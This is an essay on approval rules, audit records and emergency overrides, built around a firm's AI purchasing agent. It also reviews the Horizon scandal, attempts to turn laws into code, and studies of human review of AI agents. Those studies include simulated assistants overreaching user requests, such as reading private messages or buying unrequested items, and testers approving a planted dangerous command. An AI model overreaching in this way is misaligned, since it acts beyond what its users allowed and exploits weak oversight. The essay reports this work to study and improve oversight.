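A second person has to be available. Suppose the firm authorises Ana, Ben and Dina to approve payments, and each is available 80% of the time, independently of the others. Ana's agent works at all hours, so it may submit a payment when she is unavailable.

If any of the three could approve, the payment would get stuck only when all three were away:

```
1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.992
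```

If Ana and two other people are each available 80% of the time, independently of one another, at least one of the three is available 99.2% of the time. Ana can't approve this request because her agent made it. At least one of the other two is available 96% of the time (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). If the firm wants both of them to approve, they are both available only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

These percentages are easier to judge as payments. A firm with 250 large payments a year would see roughly this:

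| Approval required | Chance of getting it at once | Payments held up |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three, including Ana | 99.2% | 2 |
| Either Ben or Dina | 96% | 10 |
| Both Ben and Dina | 64% | 90 |
| Any two of Ben, Dina and a newly appointed approver | 89.6% | 26 |

Excluding the requester therefore makes only eight more payments late each year, and most of those will wait only until somebody is back at their desk. Requiring approval from two people other than the requester causes substantial delay in a small group, though appointing one more approver removes most of the extra delay. In a firm with only two approvers, excluding Ana leaves only Ben to approve, and one payment in five has to wait for him.

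The real figures are probably worse, because absences aren't independent. People go to lunch together and take the same week off in August. Nash and Poland noticed the lunch problem in 1990. If the only person at their desk has already handled an earlier step, the rules stop the work, and staff will "borrow" a colleague's password to continue.

Their remedy keeps the rule intact. Another person who is qualified to do the earlier step repeats it and takes over responsibility for it, which frees the first person to perform the later step. If Ana is the only approver in the office, a junior buyer could check her request from scratch and become its requester, and Ana could then approve it. With agents, the replacement has to be a different person, because Ana would still be the requester if a second agent of hers repeated the request. In a true emergency, some systems let one person go ahead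 at once and explain later.

Agents put more strain on approvers than people do. If an agent prepares forty large payments a day, Ben may have time for little else, and none can go out until he approves it. GitHub had a similar problem with Copilot. A person had to press a button before Copilot's changes could trigger a project's automated jobs, such as tests, because those jobs can have access to passwords and other secrets. Waiting for that approval delayed Copilot's work. In March 2026, GitHub gave administrators a setting to remove the step and warned them about the risk (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

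Letting an agent approve is tempting for the same reason. GitHub says a Copilot review usually takes under 30 seconds, which no colleague can match. A firm under pressure could reserve people's approvals for the payments where a mistake would do the most harm and let software check the rest. That seems better than requiring a second person everywhere and then letting an agent act as that person, because the firm would be open about where it needs a second person.

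### Access to model weights

AI developers use two-person rules to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back, so checking beforehand is worth considerable delay.

When Anthropic brought in a stricter level of protection for its models in May 2025, called ASL-3, it listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among its security controls. OpenAI wrote in June 2024, in an account of how it secures its research computers, that access to resources containing weights required approval from more than one party. Both statements are the companies' own descriptions of their practice at the time, and outsiders can't easily check them. (EU law has a two-person check of its own, for certain biometric identifications.)

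The rule for weights has the same problem as the payment rule. An engineer's agent might ask for access to run an experiment, and if the engineer can approve the request, one person has satisfied a rule that requires two. The developer needs to trace the request back to the engineer and send it to someone else for approval. It also has to decide how much the approval covers, since an agent can copy files far faster than the engineer could by hand.

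## What common rules add to accountability

When someone else has to approve Ana's payment, or an engineer's request for model weights, the log records the approver's name as well as the requester's. If the payment turns out to be wrong, the firm will want to hold somebody accountable. That can mean three things, and each may apply to a different person.

Attribution means establishing who did something. Answerability is a duty to explain it to someone with a right to ask. Liability means bearing the consequences, such as repaying the money, losing a job or going to prison. Suppose the firm pays the 14,000-euro invoice and the laptops never arrive. The firm can use the log to attribute the payment to Ana's agent. Ana has to explain why her agent requested it, and Ben has to explain why he approved it. Whatever they say, the firm bears the loss unless it can get the money back from the supplier.

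Common rules, which cover people as well as agents, clearly help with attribution, because Ana's own payments go through the same check as her agent's and leave the same kind of record. But the firm could get most of this benefit by logging everybody and blocking only agents. Anyone who wants common rules only to find out who did what should probably use a common log instead.

The rule itself matters more for answerability. A plain log shows that Ana paid 14,000 euros. If the system also applied a rule to her, the log shows which rule it was and how her payment satisfied it. She can hardly claim she didn't know the limit if the system refused her a payment over it an hour earlier. The same entry protects her if the payment was in order and her manager later tries to blame her.

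Liability depends on contracts, employment law and criminal law, and a firm can't change those by editing its payment rule. The rule can only supply evidence, for example that Ana knew about the limit.

### A record of one payment

Here are two records of the payment that Ana's agent made with Ben's approval. The first comes from a policy system that covers only the agent, and the second from one that also covers people.

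| Field | Agent-only record | Common record |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | (none) | Ana |
| Agent | purchasing-agent-3 | purchasing-agent-3 |
| Principal | (none) | Ana |
| Action | Pay invoice 2207, 14,000 euros | Pay invoice 2207, 14,000 euros |
| Approver | "Approved: yes" | Ben |
| Policy version | Payments, version 4 | Payments, version 4 |
| Decision | Permitted | Permitted |
| Time | Paid 10:14 | Requested 10:02, approved 10:13, paid 10:14 |

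Ana appears twice in the common record because she asked for the payment and the agent acts for her. If Dina had told Ana's agent to pay, the two entries would name different people.

An auditor can use either record to find out what the agent did and under which rule. Only the common record also shows who wanted the laptops, who agreed to pay for them, whether those were different people, and how long the approver had the request before answering it.

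The difference is larger when Ana pays by hand after the agent-only rule stops her agent. The agent's log ends with a refusal, even though the payment went through. The payment system presumably has some record of Ana's login, so an investigator could work out what happened, but only by matching two logs that nobody designed to fit together.

Bucci and Lu argue that a record of an action should also include what authority the agent relied on, under what conditions, and where in the chain the decision to act occurred. They think identifying only the immediate actor is not enough when somebody has to trace an action back to a person or an institution.

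Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose "decision journals" that record people's approvals and overrides alongside the agent's actions and the policy conditions that applied. They illustrate this with an agent that writes emails, but don't present the example as a test. In their sample log, the agent finishes a draft and then asks for approval from the "initiator", the person who started the task. This is a complete record of one person's decision, but if a payment also needed a second person's approval, a log in the same form would look equally complete without it, and the firm would have to notice the omission.

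### From a record to someone who must answer for it

The argument that a common record makes people answerable has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system records every relevant act.
2. Each record names the right person.
3. That person had a real choice.
4. So the firm can fairly ask that person to answer for the act.

It is easy to assume that all three premises hold, but each can fail fairly easily. Three buyers might share a login called "purchasing". Ben might approve forty payments in ten minutes because his taxi is waiting. Ana might be unable to close the month in the software until she confirms the stock count on her screen, with no button for disputing it.

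| Situation | Did the system record every relevant act? | Does the record name the right person? | Did that person have a real choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared login | Yes | No | Nobody can tell |
| Hurried approval | It recorded Ben's click, but not whether he read anything | Yes | Yes, within limits |
| Only one option | It recorded Ana's confirmation, but not her objection | Yes | No |

With the shared login, the firm knows only that one of three people made the payment. It could ask all three, but two had no part in it and can't explain it, and the third can keep quiet. Bucci and Lu attribute some credential sharing to systems that don't let people delegate only part of their access, so they hand over the whole login. The person to ask may then be whoever chose the system.

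The hurried approval is harder to judge, because Ben could have refused to approve anything until he was back. If he was simply in a rush to leave, he should answer for it. But if the firm had appointed no other approver and forty suppliers were waiting, he would have got into trouble whether he approved or refused.

Ana's stock count is the clearest failure. The record is accurate about who clicked and when, but misleading, because a reader will take the click as her agreement. A text box for objections would improve accountability here more than any improvement in how the firm identifies its users.

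Even the first premise is doubtful in practice. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action their agents take. Records also go missing for ordinary technical reasons, as some did from Jing's log. If the missing entry is Ana's request for advice before she paid, the rest of the log makes her look reckless.

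### How carefully people review agents' requests

The third premise is most doubtful for approvals, because a person who approves dozens of requests a day may not be making a real decision about any of them. Researchers have recently begun to measure this.

The largest test is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before running commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

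Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with that classifier, so it had an interest in human review looking bad. The testers were also working on somebody else's code in an environment they had no reason to protect, and people may well take more care with their own files. But there is similar evidence from everyday use, where users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that people do engage when a request is infrequent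 and about something they understand.

People outside the software industry did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, though the task was different. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

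| How participants controlled the assistant | Requests to overreach that they saw | Requests they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 238 | 40% |
| A model decided which actions to refer to them | 308 | 46% |
| Writing rules in advance | 199 | 67% |

The last row is odd, because those participants had thought about their rules beforehand. They mostly chose "ask me", and then said yes when the assistant asked. The comparison is imperfect, since they saw only the requests their own rules required the assistant to ask them about. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

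Some of these approvals were probably sincere. Of the 34 people who had to approve each action individually, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call that nobody had asked for but that does little harm. Only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. They were evidently reading the requests, and some may have been glad of the extra help. An approval rate can't show whether people agreed or weren't paying attention, unless the request is one that nobody could sensibly agree to, as in Anthropic's test.

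Attention doesn't guarantee a good review either. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests on an agent's code and inspected its output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed level even though their success at finding defects varied widely between tasks, so they couldn't tell when they were doing badly. It would be unwise to rely much on self-reports like those in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), where 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed that they read permission requests carefully.

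Some of the trouble comes from how requests are designed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking, often to escape hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Ben would be in the same position if his screen showed "Approve payment 2207?" without the supplier or the amount.

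### What an approval proves if it was a habit

If Ben reviewed invoices as badly as Anthropic's testers reviewed commands, he would stop about 14 of every 100 wrong invoices, and the rest would go out under his name.

If one invoice in a hundred is wrong and Ben never rejects a correct one, his approval reduces the chance that a given invoice is wrong from 1% to about 0.87%. If he caught nine wrong invoices in ten, it would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. An auditor who reads "approved by Ben" therefore learns almost nothing about the invoice without knowing how Ben checks invoices.

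The entry still proves that somebody using Ben's login agreed to the payment at 10:13 and that the rule's formal condition was met. If Ben doesn't share his login, the firm can attribute the approval to him. But a habitual approval can't establish that Ben knew what he was approving, which the firm would need to know before accusing him of helping with a fraud.

It may, however, establish that Ben neglected a job he had agreed to do. Habit alone isn't an excuse, and a finance officer who never reads invoices bears some blame. How much depends on whether he could have read them. If an invoice takes ten minutes to check properly, forty a day take six hours and forty minutes. A firm that gives Ben one hour for the job allows ninety seconds for each invoice, and has in effect decided that nobody will check them properly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that reviewers who mostly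 approve can eventually lose the knowledge they need to review at all.

So the firm should also record when the request appeared on Ben's screen, what it showed him, when he answered and how many other requests he handled that day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise as the agent's work gets more complicated. These warning signs can mislead, since ten seconds may be enough to review a routine monthly invoice. Being timed would also be unpleasant, and Ben could defeat the measurement by leaving each invoice open for longer than he needs. The firm would do better to use the figures to decide when he needs help than to discipline him.

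### The moral crumple zone

If the firm ignores all this, Ben becomes a "moral crumple zone". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) to compare people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, because the nearest person absorbs the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent.

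One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. They received much of the blame. Another of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and returned control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude.

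The operators and pilots did make mistakes, and Elish's argument doesn't depend on their being blameless. She is concerned that responsibility falls on the person visibly in charge at the end, while control over the outcome was spread among designers, managers and machines.

A common policy can make this worse. Ben's name doesn't appear in an agent-only log, so an investigator has to look at the agent, its settings and the people who bought it. Once the log lists Ben as the approver, the investigator can easily blame him and look no further. A firm might even keep a human approval step that catches almost nothing because it provides somebody to blame.

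The same record can also protect Ben if it is detailed enough. Suppose it shows that he had ninety seconds, that the screen left out the supplier's name and that he had asked twice for a deputy. It would then give reason to hold his manager responsible instead. Common records therefore spread blame fairly only if they also cover the people who set the workload and write the rules.

### When the rule's author should answer

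If the payment rule holds up a correct invoice and the supplier charges a late fee, Ana shouldn't have to answer for the delay, because she did what the system allowed. Whoever wrote the rule should explain the delay, because the rule depends on Ben and doesn't provide for his holidays.

That case is easy because the rule determined the outcome. In general, responsibility shifts from the person bound by a rule to the rule's author to the extent that the rule left the person no acceptable alternative, the person did nothing to cause the situation, and the author knew or should have known that the rule could have this effect. If Ana left the invoice in a drawer for three weeks, so that only an immediate payment could meet the deadline, she is partly responsible for the late fee even though the rule blocked the payment.

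Warnings change how answerable the rule's author and Ana are. The first time the rule misfires, its author may reasonably reply that nobody could have foreseen the problem. Once Ana has reported it and the author has left the rule alone, the author can no longer reasonably say that. For the same reason, Ana becomes more answerable if she knows that a rule is harmful and has an easy way to report it but never does.

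People bound by rules can abuse this reasoning. "The system wouldn't let me" is sometimes true, but it can also be an excuse for not trying anything else. An enforced rule removes one option, and Ana may still be able to ring the supplier, ask for more time or find somebody who can help. She should answer for how she used her remaining options.

This works only if people can find out who wrote the rule. A policy version in the log is useful only when the firm also records who approved that version, why, and what complaints came in afterwards. (Who should have the power to change or overrule a rule is a separate question.) If the author had an AI model draft the rule, the person who put it into force should answer for it, as Ana does for her agent. The firm should remember that this person may have approved the draft with as little care as Anthropic's testers.

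Liability can fall on someone other than the person at fault. The supplier's contract is with the buying firm, so the firm owes the late fee whether Ana, Ben or the author of the rule was at fault.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office case shows how much damage a trusted record can do. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Most branches belonged to sub-postmasters, who ran them under contract. They entered their sales in Horizon and compared the cash they held with the figure it showed. If Horizon's figure was higher, the Post Office told them to make up the difference.

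Faults in the Horizon software made it show shortfalls that didn't exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on its data.

All three premises of the argument for answerability could fail for those records, though they appeared to hold. Horizon logged transactions with a user and a time, and the sub-postmaster had confirmed the accounts. But Horizon's figures included errors the system itself had made, so its records weren't reliably records of what anyone had done. The High Court found in 2019 that Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that some of these could look like the sub-postmaster's own. Sub-postmasters also had little real choice about confirming the accounts, because they had to accept the balance to begin a new accounting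 period and Horizon offered no way to register a dispute. Those who confirmed a figure they knew didn't match the cash had signed a false account, and the Post Office prosecuted some of them for it.

The sub-postmasters were a crumple zone. They had the least access to the system's workings, but their contracts and the courts made them liable for its mistakes, and they faced criminal penalties.

The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or at least should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office falsely maintained that the system's data was always accurate. The volume deals mainly with the harm to people and compensation. Some of those harmed had used their savings to cover losses that never happened,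 and the inquiry found a real possibility that thirteen people had taken their own lives as a result.

Parliament quashed most of the Horizon convictions by an Act in 2024. Before Horizon, branches had used a program called Capture, which also produced errors. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it. The woman convicted in that case has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the outcome.

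### The English presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), in which the UK government asked the public whether this should change, describes it as a common-law presumption. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer's record in a criminal trial to show first that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law, recommended the repeal.

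A defendant can rebut the presumption in principle, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the burden falls on whoever challenges the evidence, often the party least familiar with the technology. A sub-postmaster needed Fujitsu's error logs to show that Horizon was faulty, but needed some sign of a fault before anyone would take a request for the logs seriously.

The government has a partial defence of the rule. According to DIGIT, it attributed the wrongful convictions to failures to examine and disclose evidence. Those failures were real, and section 69 might not have prevented them, since a Post Office manager could have signed a statement that Horizon was working and believed it. But the presumption gave prosecutors less reason to ask about Horizon's faults, because they did not have to prove that it worked.

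Almost every trial now includes messages, phone records or camera footage, and digital evidence is common in rape cases. Trials could also become much slower if the prosecution again had to prove in each case that every device was working, and defendants could raise pointless objections to a text message that both sides know is genuine. A sensible reform would probably treat a copied message differently from a figure calculated by software, a distinction the government's consultation raised.

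In early 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner, met the minister and had the impression that she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, and leave the statute unchanged.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it approved draft rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The drafts are meant to help courts comply with existing legislation on hearsay and computer evidence. The committee was wary of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. Its next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, left the part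 of the rules on hearsay unchanged. The presumption was therefore still in force in mid-2026, after the scandal, and the proposed rules would soften its effects without abolishing it.

*Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, refers to revelations that the courts service had covered up a software fault that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear.

In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a person accused because of a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Employers can address this problem for their own staff without waiting for Parliament. If the buying firm accuses Ana based on its payment log, it can give her the full entries before she has to reply, along with the system's known faults and a list of everyone who could have written to the log. It can also require anyone who relies on the log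 to show that it was working that day.

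## What people do when a rule does not fit the case

A good log doesn't help Ana if the rule is wrong for her invoice. When the supplier is about to cancel and Ben is on a plane, she can accept the refusal, use an official exception if the firm has provided one, or find an unofficial way around the rule. Her choice will depend on how much trouble each option is and whether she thinks the rule was ever meant for a case like this.

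### One speed limit, 52 programs

Some rules go wrong because whoever turned them into code had to settle questions that the wording left open. Shay, Hartzog and colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) using one of the simplest laws, the speed limit. They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave 52 programmers the readings and the route's speed limits. Each programmer worked alone to write a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets.

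The programmers were computer science students at the West Point military academy, and they had two weeks to do the work. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group worked from a written specification. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that a computer scientist and an attorney had both reviewed that specification.

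The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* describes programs, written by students, that issued speeding tickets from the same data. The results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every reading above the limit. Some students who had followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

An officer with a speed gun takes a reading or two, so nobody had needed to decide whether ten minutes of speeding is one offence or six hundred. The programmers had to decide because a car's computer takes readings all the time. They also had to choose how much speeding to tolerate. Suppose a car takes one reading a second and goes over the limit three times: for 20 seconds by up to 3 mph, for 100 seconds by up to 4 mph, and for 120 seconds by up to 7 mph.

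| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 240 |
| One for each stretch above the limit | 3 |
| One for each stretch that goes more than 5 mph over | 1 |
| One for each stretch that goes more than 10 mph over | 0 |

None of these programs has a bug. They differ because the sentence "the limit is 50" doesn't say what counts as one offence.

Some violations in the experiment were also almost unavoidable. On hilly roads the car exceeded the speed limit even with cruise control set to it, which the Uehiro Centre's post gives as a reason for allowing some margin.

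Afterwards, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all said no except one, who would do it if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

These students had no legal training, but another study included participants who did. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn an excerpt from US bankruptcy law into a program that tells members of the public how the law applies to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, while six paired a computer scientist with a senior law student. Most of the tools gave wrong advice and made the law seem stricter than it is, even when the team included a law student. The participants didn't notice their mistakes.

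Agreeing on the terms first may help more. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes earlier work in which legally trained people coded Australia's Copyright Act. Their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on what the key terms meant.

The payment rule also has such gaps. If a supplier charges 9,500 euros plus 20% tax, the total is 11,400 euros, and the rule doesn't specify which figure to compare with 10,000. Whoever writes the code will pick one, probably without asking the finance director. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) found the same problem in the regulation of tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. Because the text was often unclear, programmers were deciding what was lawful instead of legislators. The paper argues that such texts should be as precise as mathematics, and considers making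 the program the official law. That would settle what the rule is, but it wouldn't help a driver whose situation nobody had thought of.

### Cases that nobody thought of

In a later law review article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, the same team (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) points out that a program needs someone to make every decision about context in advance. They quote Plato, who thought that people and their actions vary too much for any law to be best for everyone at all times. If Plato was right, better drafting will reduce the number of cases a rule does not fit but never eliminate them.

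They propose that whoever automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human judgement, and even some inefficiency, at another. A city that detects speeding automatically could leave it to a person to decide whether to fine the driver. (For some automated decisions, the law gives people a right to human review.)

Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that letting officials decide whom to let off can introduce bias, which automated enforcement can reduce because it is consistent. If the finance director can waive the payment rule, they will probably do so more readily for people they like.

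Hartzog and colleagues also worry that automated accusations take almost no effort to make, while the accused have to spend their own time getting mistakes corrected. At the conference where the team presented the experiment, people discussed software that removes legitimate videos from YouTube, and the legal scholar Harry Surden concluded that appealing should be as easy as taking something down. The payment system can refuse Ana in milliseconds, and if asking for an exception takes her an afternoon, she'll look for something quicker.

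### A correct refusal after the deposit

Software that correctly refuses one step of a job can still do harm, because the earlier steps may already have cost somebody money.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant agent to secure a rented flat. The agent may pay a holding deposit up to a set limit, and may send only the documents that the application requires. It pays the deposit, which takes the flat off the market. The user will lose the deposit if the application isn't completed. The assistant then hands the paperwork to the letting agency's agent, which demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects that this goes beyond what the user allowed, and stops the whole job.

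The monitor's decision was correct, because the agency should not have asked for the data. The user still loses the deposit, has no flat, and gets a generic error message. The monitor gave the user no choice, whereas Bhatia and Neuman observe that a person dealing with the agency could have negotiated, complained to someone more senior, or decided to hand over the data and save the deposit.

The payment rule can cause the same problem for Ana. Suppose her agent pays a 3,000-euro deposit on the 14,000-euro order, which the rule allows. The remaining 11,000 euros are due on Friday and need Ben's approval. If Ben is away until Monday and the deposit lapses, the firm loses 3,000 euros even though the rule worked as written for both payments.

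Bhatia and Neuman's remedy adapts a database technique from 1987 called Sagas. A designer breaks a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action, which undoes or makes up for that step if a later one fails. Some agent systems already do this in the agent's plan. Bhatia and Neuman object that the plan stays behind when the job crosses to another organisation. The letting agency's agent never sees it, and receives only a capability token, a digital pass that states what its holder may do. They therefore want the compensating action written into the token when the system issues it. For the laptops, the token might contain:

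```
may:   pay the supplier a deposit of up to 3,000 euros
if a later step fails:
       cancel the order
       claim back whatever is refundable
       tell Ana what happened
```

This helps with a pending charge or a reserved budget but not with the flat, since Bhatia and Neuman concede that no compensating action can return a forfeited deposit. In such cases, they think that before the system stops, it should briefly set out what it has completed, what it has undone, what is still pending and what nobody can reverse, and let the user choose which loss to accept. They have no solution for cases where the user is asleep and can't answer.

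Letting the user choose has a drawback they don't discuss. A dishonest agency could take deposits first and then demand data from people who now have money to lose. The agency would gain nothing from this if the monitor simply refused. It would often be better for the agent to get the full list of documents before it pays anything, or for Ben to approve the whole 14,000 euros before the deposit goes out.

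A refusal can also trigger a search for another way to do the job. In a simulated Mars mission that Johnson and colleagues describe, an astronaut asked a robot to take a picture, but a KAoS policy forbade the robot to move because of an earlier task. The failure obliged the robot to notify the astronaut and, once the astronaut agreed, to try to pass the job to another machine that could do it. A second robot took over. A payment system could similarly notify Ana that Ben is away and offer to send the request to Dina.

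Bhatia and Neuman worry that if software quietly undoes most mistakes, developers may put less effort into preventing them. Users dislike constant requests for confirmation, so a developer has a reason to let the agent guess more often, and other people bear much of the harm when it fails. Economists call this moral hazard. Safety engineers have a similar idea, risk compensation, in which drivers with seatbelts and better brakes take more risks. Researchers still dispute how large this effect is, and Bhatia and Neuman present their version as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in agents.

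Their answer is to count every recovery against the reputation of the agent that caused it, even if no harm remains. They compare this to how aviation records near misses. But this gives the agent's developer a reason to trigger fewer recoveries, including some that users need. Aviation schemes often protect people who report a near miss from punishment so that they will keep reporting.

### How an emergency override works

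Hospitals have dealt with ill-fitting access rules for longer than most organisations. Norwegian guidance, in *Fact sheet 14*, requires health organisations to give people access only to the patient data they need for their tasks. But a doctor can't always predict which patients she will treat. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, argues that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, and that in a crisis getting the information matters more than privacy. Clinicians therefore need a way to get access that the rules would deny them.

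An emergency override usually works like this:

1. A doctor tries to open the record of an unconscious patient from another department. The system tells her that this is outside her normal access and offers an override.
2. She gives a reason, either by typing it or by choosing one from a list.
3. The record opens at once, without anyone's approval. A careful system opens only this record, and only for a limited time.
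4. The system marks the entry in the log as an override and alerts somebody, such as the hospital's privacy officer.
5. Later, someone other than the doctor checks whether the reason was true and good enough. If it wasn't, she has to explain herself.

The common name, "break-glass", comes from fire alarms behind a small pane of glass. Anyone can break the glass, but not without people noticing.

An override relies on the threat of a sanction to deter misuse, instead of preventing it. This is often reasonable for medical records, because a doctor who can't learn about an allergy may kill the patient, which is worse than the harm done by reading one record without need. It is less suitable when a single misuse is both serious and irreversible, as with copying model weights. The threat also works only if someone carries out the fifth step and reviews the overrides. Otherwise the hospital has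 in practice removed the rule, and doctors only have to dismiss a pop-up window.

### When staff use the exception every day

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient record system, which relied heavily on exceptions. So many staff used the exceptions, and so often, that Rostad and Edsberg concluded they could no longer be considered exceptions. Nobody could audit the log for misuse, because it was too large and too many of the stated reasons were uninformative.

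An invented example shows why volume matters. Suppose people use the override ten times a month to snoop on a neighbour or a former partner, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each entry.

| Overrides in a month | Improper ones | Share that is improper | Time to review them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 10 | About 8 hours |
| 20,000 | 10 | 1 in 2,000 | About 1,670 hours |

With a hundred overrides, one person can review everything in a day and will find something worth asking about every hour or so. With 20,000, the hospital would need about ten full-time reviewers, and each would spend nearly a month reading legitimate entries for every improper one they found. They would soon stop checking carefully, much as people who approve agents' requests all day do.

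Heavy use of the override also changes how staff behave. A nurse who overrides the rule twice a year will probably think about it and give a real reason, but one who does it fifteen times a shift will click the first reason in the list. The snooper clicks the same one, so the stated reason no longer distinguishes them. The threat of review also fades, because everybody knows that nobody has ever been asked about an override.

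A hospital can make review more practical by relying less on stated reasons. *Loggføring av aktivitet og kontroll av logger* (Hovind, 2025) describes how one Norwegian hospital trust checks its logs. For systematic checks, the trust uses the employee's job history and the patient's history of stays as well as details of the access itself. If a nurse was working on the patient's ward at the time, the access is probably fine whatever reason she typed. Reviewers can then concentrate on accesses with no such connection. The method will miss a nurse who snoops on a patient in her own ward, and it will flag a specialist who advised a colleague by phone.

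When staff override a rule every day for the same good reason, that is a fairly clear sign that the rule needs changing. If half the overrides in the log come from anaesthetists who see patients the evening before surgery, the hospital should give anaesthetists access to the next day's patients. Each such change leaves fewer overrides to review, which makes the improper ones easier to find.

### Letting software declare the emergency

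An override lets a person decide that the situation is an emergency. KAoS, the policy system from the pier exercise, has also been used to test leaving that decision to software. In one of Johnson and colleagues' demonstrations, an operator had forbidden robots to enter an area. When a monitoring component called Kaa detected a fire there, it authorised a single override of the policy so that robots capable of helping could go in. Kaa also changed what the robots could do as the US government's published threat level rose from green to yellow to red.

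Johnson and colleagues say that anyone who has worked with robots has run into a constraint that needed a "work-around". They would rather write the workaround into the policy and specify when it applies.

An automatic exception is fast and works when no person is available to ask for it. Nobody can invoke it just to save time, so it doesn't become a habit through convenience. But the software has to detect the emergency. Sensors can detect a fire's heat and smoke, but when a patient seems confused and mentions a drug she can't name, a doctor notices the emergency and the record system doesn't. The exceptions in the demonstration also applied only to robots, so it provides little evidence of how people would react to software that decided when they might break a rule.

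For payments, an automatic exception would be dangerous if it depended on claims of urgency, which are common in payment fraud. The evidence that the supplier is about to cancel is an email from the supplier, and a fraudster can write the same email. Software can more safely react to facts that an outsider doesn't control, such as Ben's calendar. If Ben is on leave, the system can send his requests to a deputy the firm chose beforehand. Every payment still involves a second person, so this isn't really an exception.

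### Barcodes on the doorframe

If the official route is slow or doesn't exist, people make their own. The best-known study of this comes from hospital wards, where many nurses have to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the drug before giving it. Software checks both against the prescription and warns the nurse if the patient, drug, dose or time is wrong.

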